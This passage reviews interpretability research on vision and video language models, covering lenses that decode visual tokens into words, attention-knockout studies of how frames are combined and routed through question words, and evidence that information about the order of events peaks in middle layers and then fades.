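In each trained model, they sampled 100 patches at nine depths and had GPT-5 judge the top five words from each lens. GPT-5 saw the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and found that it agreed with them in 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance agreement, which works out at about 51% here:

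kappa = (0.844 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.68

Averaged over all fifteen models and all layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. In most of the nine trained models, the LatentLens figure stayed between 60 and 85% at every layer, though it fell to about 53% at the last layer of some OLMo models. The logit lens figure stayed below 25% in the lower layers of all nine and reached 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. So the late rise does appear with the logit lens, but LatentLens can interpret many of the visual tokens from the first layer.

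The tuned lens, which fits a correction for each layer, did not eliminate the gap. The table shows the average percentage of interpretable tokens in the four trained models on which Krojer and colleagues tried the tuned lens.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
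| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

This is less surprising given that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and the final output at an image position doesn't have to describe the patch there.

DINOv2 learned from images alone, yet its tokens were about as interpretable as those of the other encoders, so the words can't simply be left over from an encoder's training on captions. The projector doesn't need to be elaborate either. Replacing it with a single matrix changed the interpretability score by only 0.2 percentage points in the OLMo and CLIP model. However, the DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions, scoring 4.4 out of 10 on average against 6.8 for the others, so readable tokens evidently don't guarantee good image descriptions.

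The 68% also depends on a lenient criterion. In one of the researchers' own variants of the OLMo and CLIP model, trained for only 100 steps, about 12% of tokens passed, so words from captions don't pass automatically. But in another variant, whose projector they trained only to help answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, about 38% of tokens still passed, and a few generic words such as "background" and "outside" recurred often. A score near 40% may therefore give little information about what a patch shows.

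*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applied a much stricter criterion, comparing visual tokens with the input word table and counting an object's token only if its annotated label was among the five best matches. About 2% of object tokens passed at the input and about 10% after layer 7. Much of the gap between 2% and 68% comes from accepting related words and using words in context as references. Even the strict count levelled off far earlier than the logit-lens curves for video, which rise in the last third of the network.

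### Why early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens can match a visual token with text from any stored layer, so it also shows which text layer the token resembles most. In the model pairing OLMo with SigLIP, most of the best matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8 of 32. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16 of 28, whatever layer the visual token was in. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. All six finished models show it too, although the leap in Qwen2-VL-7B is only to layer 4.

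Words get their context only in the early layers of the language model, but image patches have already taken in context from the rest of the image in the vision encoder. A visual token therefore enters the language model in a state more like that of a word several layers in. In the trained models, the language model then changes it only slowly. The cosine similarity between a visual token and its input version often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for text it often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. But in Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the similarity for visual tokens falls from 0.96 to 0.10 with depth.

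Visual tokens change slowly partly because their vectors are long. If a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a token of length 100, the new token has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the old one. If the token has length 5, the similarity is 0.71. When Fan and colleagues shrank a model's visual tokens to 1% of their length, the layers transformed them much as they transform text, and the model understood images less well.

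Another experiment tested whether the early layers are needed by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B with visual tokens that skipped the first layers and joined the text further up. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the normal model, 53.3 when visual tokens entered at layer 5, and 51.3 at layer 10. Retraining gave the model a chance to adapt, so the normal model may still make some use of those layers, but it doesn't need them to turn patches into something the rest of the network can use.

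The leap may also explain some of the delay that Venhoff and colleagues measured. A visual token at layer 1 that resembles text from layer 8 would fit their layer-1 autoencoder badly, even if its meaning were already readable. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same kinds of measurement and reports that the delay does not occur in every language model.

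### From a word back to an image

The early meaning might still come from the captions or the judge. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) avoided captions by working from text to image. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the vectors of its patches pointed in the same direction as the word's vector. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in making the image, what it showed.

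GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 50% of the activities and 70% of the seasons in images built to match each word's layer-1 vector. The sets were small (ten animals, ten activities and four seasons), and GPT-5 had a hint about the category, which makes a season easy to guess. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. Recognition dropped sharply in the middle layers, but this doesn't prove that words and images are unrelated there, because the search for a suitable image may have failed. The successes are stronger evidence, because a different model would be unlikely to recognise the right animal if words and images had nothing in common at layer 1.

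### The low scores of larger models

LatentLens did worse on some of the finished models. The two Molmo models averaged 86% and 78%, while Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged between 55% and 62%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B reached only 33–35%, no better than generic words scored in the top-or-bottom experiment. These low scores left a serious gap in the case for early meaning, especially because LLaVA-NeXT-34B belongs to a family that Zhang and colleagues studied with video.

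In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored text vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens regardless of the image. This can happen when some entries of the vectors are large in every visual token. Those entries then dominate the cosine, and the differences between a towel and a bag barely affect it. The researchers corrected for this by z-scoring each entry:

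corrected entry = (entry − its mean) / its standard deviation

They calculated the means and standard deviations separately for visual and text vectors, using inputs that were not in the test. They applied the correction to the three models with the largest drops, which were the two larger models and Qwen2-VL-7B. Interpretability then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers, with the same images and judge.

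A different lens had already pointed to the same conclusion. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for the attention heads that a model uses to read printed words in an image. They ranked all the heads in a model by how strongly each one's output pointed to the printed word. When they disabled the top 10% of this ranking, the model could no longer transcribe words. But when they pointed the same top-ranked heads in Qwen3-VL-8B at a bird's wing, it produced "feathers". They added up these heads' weights to make one matrix L, and applied it before the output matrix W:

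p = softmax(W L h)

With L, sensible words appeared at layer 0, where the plain logit lens mostly gave noise. The lens with L scored 40.5 points higher than the uncorrected LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on three other models. The low score that the uncorrected LatentLens gave LLaVA-NeXT-34B therefore reflected a fault in the measurement more than a lack of meaning in the model's tokens.

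### Captions, video and the missing causal test

Reviewers of the LatentLens paper asked how much its results depend on the captions. In reply, the researchers reran the test with smaller random samples of the stored vectors. Across three models, 71.6% of tokens were interpretable with the full store, 67.3% with 1% of it and 58.4% with 0.1%. The number of captions matters little, but the researchers didn't vary what the captions were about. The captions mostly name objects, and 45–50% of the best matches were nouns, compared with 10–15% verbs. Krojer and colleagues accept that the captions may cause some of this imbalance. For example, a patch showing a hand lifting a towel might match "towel" partly because few captions mention lifting.

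All of these experiments used still images, and the researchers name video as follow-up work. Their result probably carries over to objects in a video, since a frame reaches the language model in much the same way as a photograph. It can't carry over fully to actions if the encoder processes each frame separately, because a token at layer 0 then contains nothing from any other frame. It may represent a hand on a towel, but not whether the hand is picking the towel up or putting it down.

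A reviewer raised the most important objection, asking whether the words that LatentLens returns affect the model's output. Krojer and colleagues answered that they don't know. They had tried deleting either interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to see which deletion made captions worse, but some models behaved so strangely that they left the results out. They defended this by arguing that one paper can establish a pattern across many models and leave the study of its effects to another. They also predicted that pushing a visual token towards a different word would often change the model's answer.

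Feucht and colleagues have since done something close to that in Qwen3-VL models. They used an approximate inverse of L to find a direction for each concept, then replaced one concept with another at the image positions:

new state = h − λ v(ant) + 4λ v(iPod)

Here λ measures how much of the "ant" direction h contains, so patches without an ant hardly change. After the edit, the model described the ant in a photograph as an iPod resting on a green plant stem, and gave it the ant's glossy reddish-brown finish. After another edit, the model described a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a classic car, presumably because the wheels and licence plate were still there. On 256 random images, these edits worked better than edits made directly with vectors from the output matrix.

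These edits show that the decoded concepts can affect what the model says about an image. They don't show at which depth this happens, because the researchers changed every layer at once. The researchers also had to add the new concept more strongly than the old one had been present. Making the same edit only at layer 0, and then only in a few later layers, would test whether the model relies on the meaning already readable at the input.

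## The view that frames are combined early and reach the answer through the question's words

Han, Cheng and colleagues found in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) that vision encoders that work frame by frame pass on almost no information about the direction of time. They trained classifiers on the output of several encoders to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. The classifiers were right 49.5–50.7% of the time for three encoders that mainly process individual frames, no better than guessing, and 88.8% of the time for the best encoder that compares frames. A model with a frame-by-frame encoder therefore has to combine the frames inside the language model.

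Kim and colleagues argue that the model combines frames in its early-to-middle layers, where the tokens of later frames draw on earlier ones. The combined information then passes from the video to the words of the question, and from those words to the last token, which produces the answer. In their version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the video-to-question transfer ends by about layer 20 of 32. Zhang and colleagues found that an object's patches decode to its name only in layers 25 to 30 of a closely related model.

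### One model before and after video training

Kim and colleagues trained a copy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image-trained model, on about 874,000 video examples. They kept the vision encoder fixed, so any difference between the original and the copy must come from the projector or the language model. They repeated the main experiments on LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Mini-InternVL-4B, which they also trained on video, and on VideoLLaMA3-7B, which they used as released.

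The questions come from five tasks in TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark designed so that a single frame is rarely enough to find the answer. In one question, the model has to choose what the person did first, and the options are "Put down the blanket" and "Took the towel". The researchers analysed only questions the model answered correctly, to exclude guesses. But a guess on a two-option question is right half the time, so some guesses probably remained.

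### Blocking attention between frames

The researchers prevented video tokens from attending to earlier frames in one window of nine layers at a time. In the video-trained copy, blocking early-to-middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer in all five tasks. Windows of 5 and 13 layers also produced clear drops, while blocking a single layer had little effect. The original image-trained model was mostly unaffected. Both models have the same connections between frames, so training on video evidently taught the copy to use them. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the image-trained model probably got more of its correct answers by guessing, and a lucky guess doesn't depend on any particular connection.

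The researchers then blocked attention between frames in half of the layers at once. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the video-trained model lost and how its answers changed when it replied in its own words.

| Task | Loss, layers 1–16 blocked | Loss, layers 17–32 blocked | Normal answer | Answer with layers 1–16 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite actions | 24.1 | 0.5 | Stand up | Sit on a chair |
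| Order of two actions | 20.2 | 0.7 | Open the plastic bag | Put a bag in the microwave |
| Scene change | 18.0 | 0.8 | From bedroom to street | From street to a different location |
| Direction of movement | 44.8 | 1.7 | Right | Left |
| Number of moving objects | 60.8 | 1.2 | Zero | Three |

The wrong answers often fit the individual frames. A person halfway out of a chair looks much the same whether standing up or sitting down, so the wrong answer "sit on a chair" fits the frames but reverses the direction of the movement.

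The tasks also differ in how much accuracy a model can lose. Accuracy starts at 100% because of the filter, and guessing would lower it by 50 points on the first three tasks, which have two options, and by 75 points on the last two, which have four. The model's accuracy fell by 36% of the possible drop on scene changes and by 81% on the number of moving objects. It could therefore still answer most scene-change questions with no attention between frames in half its layers. The question's words can attend to all eight frames, so part of the comparison may take place at those words.

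Later layers don't seem to take over when the early ones are blocked. Kim and colleagues extended the block one layer at a time from the first layer upwards, and accuracy stopped falling once the block covered the early-to-middle layers. When they worked down from the last layer, accuracy didn't fall until the block reached those same layers.

The model got some questions about direction of movement wrong. For some clips, the wrong answer depended on attention between frames, so the model had combined the frames badly. For others, it came from the static content of individual frames. The transfer from video to question to last token looked normal in both groups, so the error arose before that transfer.

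### From the video to the options

To trace the rest of the route, the researchers followed the design of *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which studied single images. In that study, information moved from the image into the question's words and reached the last position in the higher layers. The next table gives the results for video in the 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. Each number is the average percentage change in the probability of the model's answer to questions about opposite actions.

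| Layers | Frame to frame blocked | Video to question blocked | Question to last token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| 6–10 | −11.2 | −16.7 | −2.0 |
| 11–15 | −11.1 | −29.1 | −4.6 |
| 16–20 | Drop of under 5 | −9.2 | −21.7 |
| 21–25 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −28.4 |
| 26–30 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −5.7 |
| 31–35 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 36–40 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −1.9 |

Kim and colleagues counted a group of layers as part of the route if blocking it lowered the probability by more than 5%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rule gives layers 6–15 for attention between frames, 6–20 for the transfer from video to question, and 16–25 for the transfer from question to last token. The first range lies within the second, so the model starts transferring information to the question before it finishes combining the frames. The depth also varies by model. In VideoLLaMA3, blocking attention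 between frames in layers 1–5 already lowered the probability by 65%.

In these experiments, "question" includes the answer options. The last token takes information mainly from the words of the correct option and hardly any from the rest of the question. Blocking its attention to the wrong option made the correct answer more likely, probably because this removed a competing answer.

The path that information takes from the video to the correct option depends on the task. For opposite actions, the order of two actions, and scene changes, most information goes straight from the video to the option. An option such as "Take off jacket" names everything the model has to look for. The option "Down and to the right" doesn't name the moving object, which appears only in the question ("Which direction does the gray cube move in the video?"). For this task, the information goes first to the question's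 words and then to the option. The causal mask allows this because the options come after the question. When the task is to count moving objects, information takes both paths.

Attention maps suggest why the frames have to be combined first. In one clip, the word "begins" in the question attended to a blue sphere at the start, and "ends" attended to a blue sphere and a green square at the end. When attention between frames was blocked, both words attended to patches that were merely close to them in the input. Logit lens results are loosely consistent with this, since words for actions appear at the patches in later layers than words for objects.

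Attention weights alone, however, are weak evidence. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports that, in models that process sound as well as video, the last token's attention to the video rises sharply at layer 31. Yet blocking this attention in layers 31–35 left accuracy the same or slightly higher.

Kim and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token. The probability of the correct option rises sharply from about layer 20, with no earlier rise for the wrong option. The lens is more reliable here than at an image patch, because the output matrix is meant to be applied at this position.

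### Keeping only the proposed route

A knockout can show that a model uses a connection, but not that the connections found so far are enough. To test that, the researchers kept only the proposed route. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, they allowed attention between frames, from video to question, and from question to last token only in the three ranges given above. They blocked direct attention from the last token to the video in every layer. They also stopped updating the video tokens through attention after layer 20 and the question tokens after layer 25.

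The table shows accuracy in percent on TVBench and on TOMATO, another benchmark for reasoning about time. In the control, they blocked the same number of connections at random.

| Model | Connections kept (millions) | TVBench: all / route / random | TOMATO: all / route / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.8 of 25.7 | 51.5 / 51.2 / 40.1 | 30.2 / 29.2 / 23.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 14.3 of 32.2 | 55.1 / 54.6 / 41.5 | 27.2 / 27.4 / 23.8 |
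| Mini-InternVL-4B | 29.6 of 74.6 | 56.0 / 56.0 / 41.0 | 32.2 / 31.2 / 25.9 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 11.4 of 19.9 | 55.2 / 57.2 / 22.2 | 28.0 / 28.7 / 13.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT loses 0.3 points on TVBench when it keeps 42% of its connections. The researchers chose the layer ranges using only the questions about opposite actions, so the results on TOMATO test whether the route generalises. On three tasks with longer videos, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 45.5%.

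The random control is less convincing than the gap suggests. About 12.8 million of the 14.9 million connections that the researchers cut were between frames (580,608 in each of 22 of the 32 layers). A random cut, if spread evenly, also removes more than half of the connections within the question and from the question to the last token, which would damage the model's handling of language. This may have happened to VideoLLaMA3, whose 22.2% on TVBench is below the 25% expected from guessing even on four-option questions. A fairer control would remove the same kinds of connections from other layers.

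The test shows that these models can answer multiple-choice questions about as well without the direct path from the video to the last token. They could still normally use that path, because the path through the text may be a substitute, as it was in the image experiments of Salazar and colleagues.

### When there are no options

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments without answer options. They supplied the start of a reply, such as "The gray cube moves to the", and measured the probability of the next word. Blocking attention between frames in the early-to-middle layers still hurt performance, and the probability of the right answer still rose from about layer 20. Some information still passed through the question, but it now combined with the video information at the last token, partly through the direct path. Combining frames early therefore seems to be a general feature of these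 models, while the answer options matter only when the prompt contains them.

In longer replies, such as one that began "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases", the model's own words take on some of the same role. The researchers measured how the model produced each verb in these replies. The more verbs the model had already written, the more the last token drew on the reply so far, and the less it drew, relatively, on the video and the question. A word like "swings" can evidently carry information from the video to later words, much as an option does.

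The patching experiments of Salazar and colleagues showed the same dependence on the prompt, but the results also depended on the type of image. When the question was where an object was, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers followed the image tokens in every case for simple coloured shapes, but followed the text tokens in 89.9% of cases for photographs. All five of Kim and colleagues' main tasks list the possible answers, so their design favours the route through the question's words.

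### A disagreement about attention between frames

Gou and colleagues blocked the same attention between frames in every layer of four other 7-billion-parameter models. Accuracy fell only slightly on three multiple-choice benchmarks (Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema), with 32 frames per video. In separate tests, it also fell only slightly when patches couldn't attend to the rest of their own frame, but fell heavily when the text couldn't attend to the video. They concluded that the models understand a video mainly by retrieving information from it through the text's attention, with little help from attention among the video tokens.

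The choice of questions probably explains much of the conflict. Many questions about long videos can be answered from one well-chosen frame, whereas TVBench was designed to exclude them. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation on Video-MME, one of the benchmarks that Gou and colleagues used. Blocking attention between frames clearly hurt performance on questions about recognising actions but had a much smaller average effect on questions about spatial perception.

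The measured effect of blocking attention also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and blocking some attention makes 15 of those answers wrong but corrects 10 of the other 40. Accuracy on all 100 questions falls by 5 points, from 60% to 55%. Accuracy on the 60 questions the model originally got right falls by 25 points, from 100% to 75%. Gou and colleagues counted all questions, while Kim and colleagues counted only those the model originally answered correctly.

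The two studies agree on when information passes from the video to the text. Gou and colleagues let the text attend to the video up to a certain layer and blocked it afterwards. Accuracy improved most as they moved this limit from 50 to 60% of the depth, and blocking attention beyond 60% made little or no difference. With 4-layer windows, a few, such as layers 12–16, had a far larger effect than the rest. The last token counted as text in this experiment, so the results support the timing but can't show whether video information reaches that token through the question's words or directly.

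Gou and colleagues also removed all the video tokens after layer 18 of 28 in LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision. Accuracy fell by at most 1 point on any of the three benchmarks. When they also blocked attention between frames in the first 8 layers, the largest loss was 2.4 points, for LLaVA-Video on Video-MME. The computation needed for attention fell to 37% of the original.

This result fits poorly with the logit-lens curves of Zhang and colleagues. In LLaVA-OneVision, object words become decodable at the patches in layers 20–25. By those layers, the model can answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well without the patches.

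### How the order of frames enters the computation

Developers usually give each token a position encoding, a signal in the attention calculation that marks the token's place. Qwen2.5-VL uses a version for video that includes time. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model gets the order of events from this signal. They measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points, on TempCompass, a benchmark with questions about the order of events, speed, direction and gradual change.

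Reversing the frames' time labels but not the frames themselves lowered the probability by only 1.1 to 1.8 points. Reversing the frames, each with its original label, lowered it by 8.2 to 15.5 points. The second drop is at least partly correct, since a reversed clip of someone standing up shows someone sitting down. When the labels conflicted with the frame order, the model followed the frame order.

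The causal mask can account for this. Information accumulates from earlier frames to later ones, so reversing the frames changes what their tokens contain, even without any label for time.

Knockouts in windows of five layers gave a sequence similar to the one Kim and colleagues found. In this 28-layer model, blocking attention between frames had the largest effect near layer 10, with drops of 4 to 6 points. Blocking attention from the question to the frames had the largest effect near layer 15, with a drop of more than 10 points on one question type. Blocking the last token's direct attention to the frames had almost no effect at any depth, whereas blocking its attention to the question caused drops of more than 40 points on two question types. As in Kim and colleagues' main tests, most of the prompts contained the possible answers.

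Shi and colleagues add that much of the information gathers in the last frame. When the question's words could attend only to frame 1 within a window, the probability of the right answer on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 8 points. When they could attend only to frame 4, it typically fell by less than 2. A patch in the last frame also seems to depend mainly on the same place in earlier frames. When each patch could attend only to that place and its surroundings in all earlier frames, the probability fell by less than 1 additional point. It fell further when each patch could attend to the whole of the previous frame but none before that, although the last frame had about 300 tokens to attend to in both cases.

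However, the last frame isn't a complete summary. When it was the only frame the question's words could draw on throughout layers 10–20, accuracy fell from 70.8 to 67.9% on yes-or-no questions and from 75.1 to 71.9% on a second benchmark, NExT-QA. Removing all frames from layer 20 onwards changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, which agrees with Gou and colleagues.

A model that combines frames this way may still fail to judge the direction of time. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether clips ran forwards or backwards, and it was right 49.3% of the time, both before and after they trained it for the task.

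### Which words take in the video

*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of answer options most directly. It uses 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos, divided equally among space, causes and time. In each pair, one sentence describes the video correctly and the other gets a small detail wrong, such as whether a girl is walking on a carpet or on a path. The model has to choose the correct description from the two, which the prompt lists as options A and B.

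The researchers prevented one part of the text at a time from attending to the video, in every layer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and then for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Text that can't attend to the video | Space | Causes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.1 / −0.6 | −0.8 / −0.3 | −1.5 / −4.9 |
| Option A | −5.0 / −7.9 | −7.9 / −8.8 | −6.5 / −0.9 |
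| Option B | −2.6 / −6.5 | −4.9 / −8.5 | −4.5 / −0.4 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 / −10.6 | −15.5 / −12.6 | −5.1 / −10.6 |
| The model's answer | −0.4 / −1.4 | +0.3 / +0.2 | −0.7 / −1.0 |

For questions about space and causes, the options clearly matter most. Qwen2.5-VL scored 54% on space and 62% on causes without the video, compared with 67% and 81% with it. Blocking the whole prompt's attention to the video therefore removed about 90% of the video's benefit for space and 82% for causes. The answer could still attend to the video directly, but this did not make up for the loss. This is stronger evidence that video information reaches the answer through the words than the small effect of blocking the answer's own attention to the video, because another path might have compensated for that block.

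Testa and colleagues then blocked particular kinds of words in the options from attending to the video. Blocking nouns was consistently among the changes that most affected the sentence's probability. In LLaVA-OneVision, the largest effects often came from blocking the words that distinguished the two descriptions. Verbs depended more on the video in questions about time than in other questions, which makes sense if the model has to check their order. But verbs mattered less when the researchers repeated the test on English translations of 200 pairs from each group, so the finding may partly reflect the Italian wording.

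The results for time are the weakest, and the scoring is partly responsible. When the models simply answered A or B, Qwen2.5-VL was right 77% of the time and LLaVA-OneVision 73%. For the knockouts, however, the researchers needed a score for the whole sentence:

score of a sentence = sum of log P(each token | video, prompt and earlier tokens of the sentence)

The model's choice is the sentence with the higher score. By this measure, accuracy on time fell to 43% and 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Such a sum can favour common wording regardless of the video. If a model gives "after" a probability of 0.4 at the start of a sentence and "while" a probability of 0.1, the sentence with "after" starts with an advantage of log 4, or about 1.4.

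The results for individual words fit this explanation. In the 523 pairs marked by "while", the two models chose the correct description only 13% and 17% of the time. Without those pairs, their accuracy on questions about time rises to about 58% and 57%. The knockout results for time all use this sentence score, so they may reflect the models' preferences among Italian time expressions as much as the path that information about order takes.

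## The view that information about order is present and then lost

A video language model can favour the right answer in its intermediate layers and still give the wrong one. In *Before It Fades*, Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B a yes-or-no question about a clip, then asked it again with the frames in reverse order, which makes the opposite answer correct. They applied the logit lens at the last token. For the original clip, the right answer scored higher than the wrong one in every layer they show. For the reversed clip, the right answer scored higher in some intermediate layers, but the wrong answer overtook it in later layers, and the model gave the same answer both times.

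On this view, models pick up the order of events in their intermediate layers but lose it before the output. Kim and colleagues traced how information about order reaches the last token, whereas this view concerns what happens to it afterwards. Two other studies also report that this information is lost, but at the video tokens or in the parts of the model before the language model.

### The difference that reversal makes

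Shin and colleagues run each clip forwards and backwards with the same question and compare the last token's hidden state h after each layer:

normalised difference = ‖h forward − h reversed‖ / ‖h forward‖

Suppose the forward state is (3, 4) and the reversed state is (3, 1). Their difference, (0, 3), has length 3 and the forward state has length 5, so the normalised difference is 0.6. It would be 0 if frame order did not affect the last token. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at the layer where the measure peaks, the normalised difference averaged 0.169 for questions about how something changes and 0.057 for questions about speed, whose answers usually stay the same when a clip runs backwards.

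The main measurements used 50 pairs of clips from TempCompass, with yes-or-no questions whose answers flip when the clip is reversed. In all three models tested (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B), the normalised difference was low in the early layers, rose sharply to a peak in the mid-to-late layers, and then fell to roughly its starting level or below, sometimes with a small rise at the end. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the peak came at layer 20 of 28, both in the main measurements and in 18 further runs with clips from two other benchmarks, so its position doesn't depend on the particular videos.

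The decline after the peak is harder to interpret, because hidden states grow longer with depth. If later layers add (3, 4) to both states in the example, they become (6, 8) and (6, 5). They still differ by (0, 3), but the forward state now has length 10, so the normalised difference has halved to 0.3 even though no layer removed anything. This dilution can still matter, because each layer and the output matrix work on a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so a difference that makes up less of the vector tends to have less influence. But "fading" suggests that the model discards the information, and the ratio would also fall from dilution alone.

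To check that the peak is related to time, the researchers kept the same clips but asked "Is this video filmed indoors or outdoors?" and "Does a week have seven days?" The peak was much lower for both questions. The last token therefore takes in the order of frames mainly when the question requires it, rather than picking up every difference between the two videos.

However, the right answer differs between the two clips for each temporal question but not for the control questions. The peak might therefore reflect any information that separates a "yes" from a "no". A useful further control would compare two clips that differ in one object, using a question about that object. If the difference between them also peaked and then declined, the pattern would be a general feature of how these models answer questions and only weak evidence about how they represent time.

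In a knockout experiment, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to all other positions, in windows of 3 to 9 layers depending on the model. The probability of the right answer fell most when the window covered the peak. But the knockout also cut the last token off from the question, which would harm the answer to almost any question. The result therefore shows that the model gathers what it needs for its answer in these layers, but not that this includes information about order.

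### Adding the difference back

If the information fades after the peak, restoring it should improve the answers. Shin and colleagues tested this with a method they call Temporal Activation Injection. They take the difference between the two hidden states at the peak, d = h forward − h reversed, and add a portion of it to the last token after each later layer:

new state = h + β × w × d

Here w is the layer's average normalised difference divided by that of the peak layer, so layers with a smaller measured difference get a smaller addition. The constant β sets the overall strength and was 0.7 for two of the models and 0.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In the earlier example, d is (0, 3) and w is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. With β at 0.7, the method adds (0, 1.05), which changes the later state from (6, 8) to (6, 9.05). The method needs no training, but the reversed clip has to pass through the model up to the peak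 layer, which raised the time per question from 1.14 to 1.52 seconds.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after. The first three benchmarks test reasoning about time, and MVBench tests video understanding more generally.

| Model | TempCompass | TVBench | AoTBench | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 → 75.6 | 44.6 → 46.6 | 54.5 → 57.7 | 62.9 → 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 → 78.0 | 49.9 → 52.6 | 56.6 → 59.9 | 67.4 → 67.6 |
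| InternVL2.5-8B | 70.9 → 73.6 | 57.2 → 58.3 | 54.6 → 56.6 | 71.6 → 71.6 |

The gains are small but consistent, and they appear where the method would be expected to help. Three of AoTBench's five parts join a forward clip to a reversed one, so running the whole video backwards changes little, and accuracy on them hardly moved. In the part with ordinary questions about a single clip, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 46.7% to 55.3%. In a free description of a sunrise, the unmodified model called it a sunset whether the clip ran forwards or backwards, but with the method it described both versions correctly.

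The researchers also subtracted the difference vector instead of adding it. This lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TempCompass by 36.3 points on questions about how something changes, 27.4 on the order of events and 12.6 on direction, but by less than 1 point on questions about speed or about which action takes place. The vector therefore affects answers that depend on order. Adding it raised accuracy on the first three kinds of question by 6.6, 3.9 and 2.3 points. Even on questions about change, where adding it helped most, it corrected fewer than a third of the model's errors, so most errors must have another cause or need a better intervention.

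The repair could also work in a model where nothing fades. Suppose a model has a bias of 2 points towards "yes" on every video, and the video adds 1 point when "yes" is right and subtracts 1 when "no" is right. A clip whose right answer is "no" scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the model wrongly answers "yes". The reversed clip, whose right answer is "yes", scores 2 + 1 = 3. Subtracting the second score from the first gives −2, and adding 0.7 of that to the original score gives 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, which corrects the answer to "no". The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out in the difference and leaves only the video's contribution, which was present all along.

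Some of the paper's own results favour the researchers' account over this alternative. Taking the difference from layers well before the peak gave almost no gain, and later layers gave less than the peak did. A competing method, which contrasts the model's final outputs for the real video and a distorted one, improved TempCompass accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The middle layers therefore seem to hold something useful that is harder to recover at the output.

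But matching the addition to the measured decline barely affected accuracy. On TempCompass, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 75.6% with the matched weights, 75.4% with equal weights in all later layers, and 75.1% with the weights in reverse order. The method also evidently doesn't need a long decline to help. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points in Gemma4-12B, a newer model in which the difference peaked at layer 46 of 48 and so had almost no room to decline.

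### Signals never encoded and signals overridden

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* divides the errors of video models into two types. In an encoding failure, the model never builds a usable representation of what the question is about. In a prior override, the model builds that representation, but something else outweighs it, such as a claim in the prompt or an expectation about how events normally go. Changing the last layers could correct a prior override, but it couldn't recover information that was never there.

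The researchers used linear probes to tell the two apart in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One set of probes classified clips as running forwards or backwards. For this set, they used 1,300 clips, each played in both directions, and held back 400 of the resulting 2,600 videos for testing. A second set of probes classified artificial camera movement as zooming in, zooming out, panning left or panning right. The table shows accuracy in percent.

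| Stage | Direction of time (guessing: 50) | Camera motion (guessing: 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1 | 39.3 |
| Projector | 71.3 | 37.8 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2 | 36.1 |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9 | 37.4 |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4 | 32.8 |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0 | 34.2 |

They classify camera motion as an encoding failure because accuracy is low at every stage. They classify the direction of time as an override, since accuracy starts high and then falls close to chance. The override classification fits the models' behaviour, because they often describe a reversed clip as if it were running forwards.

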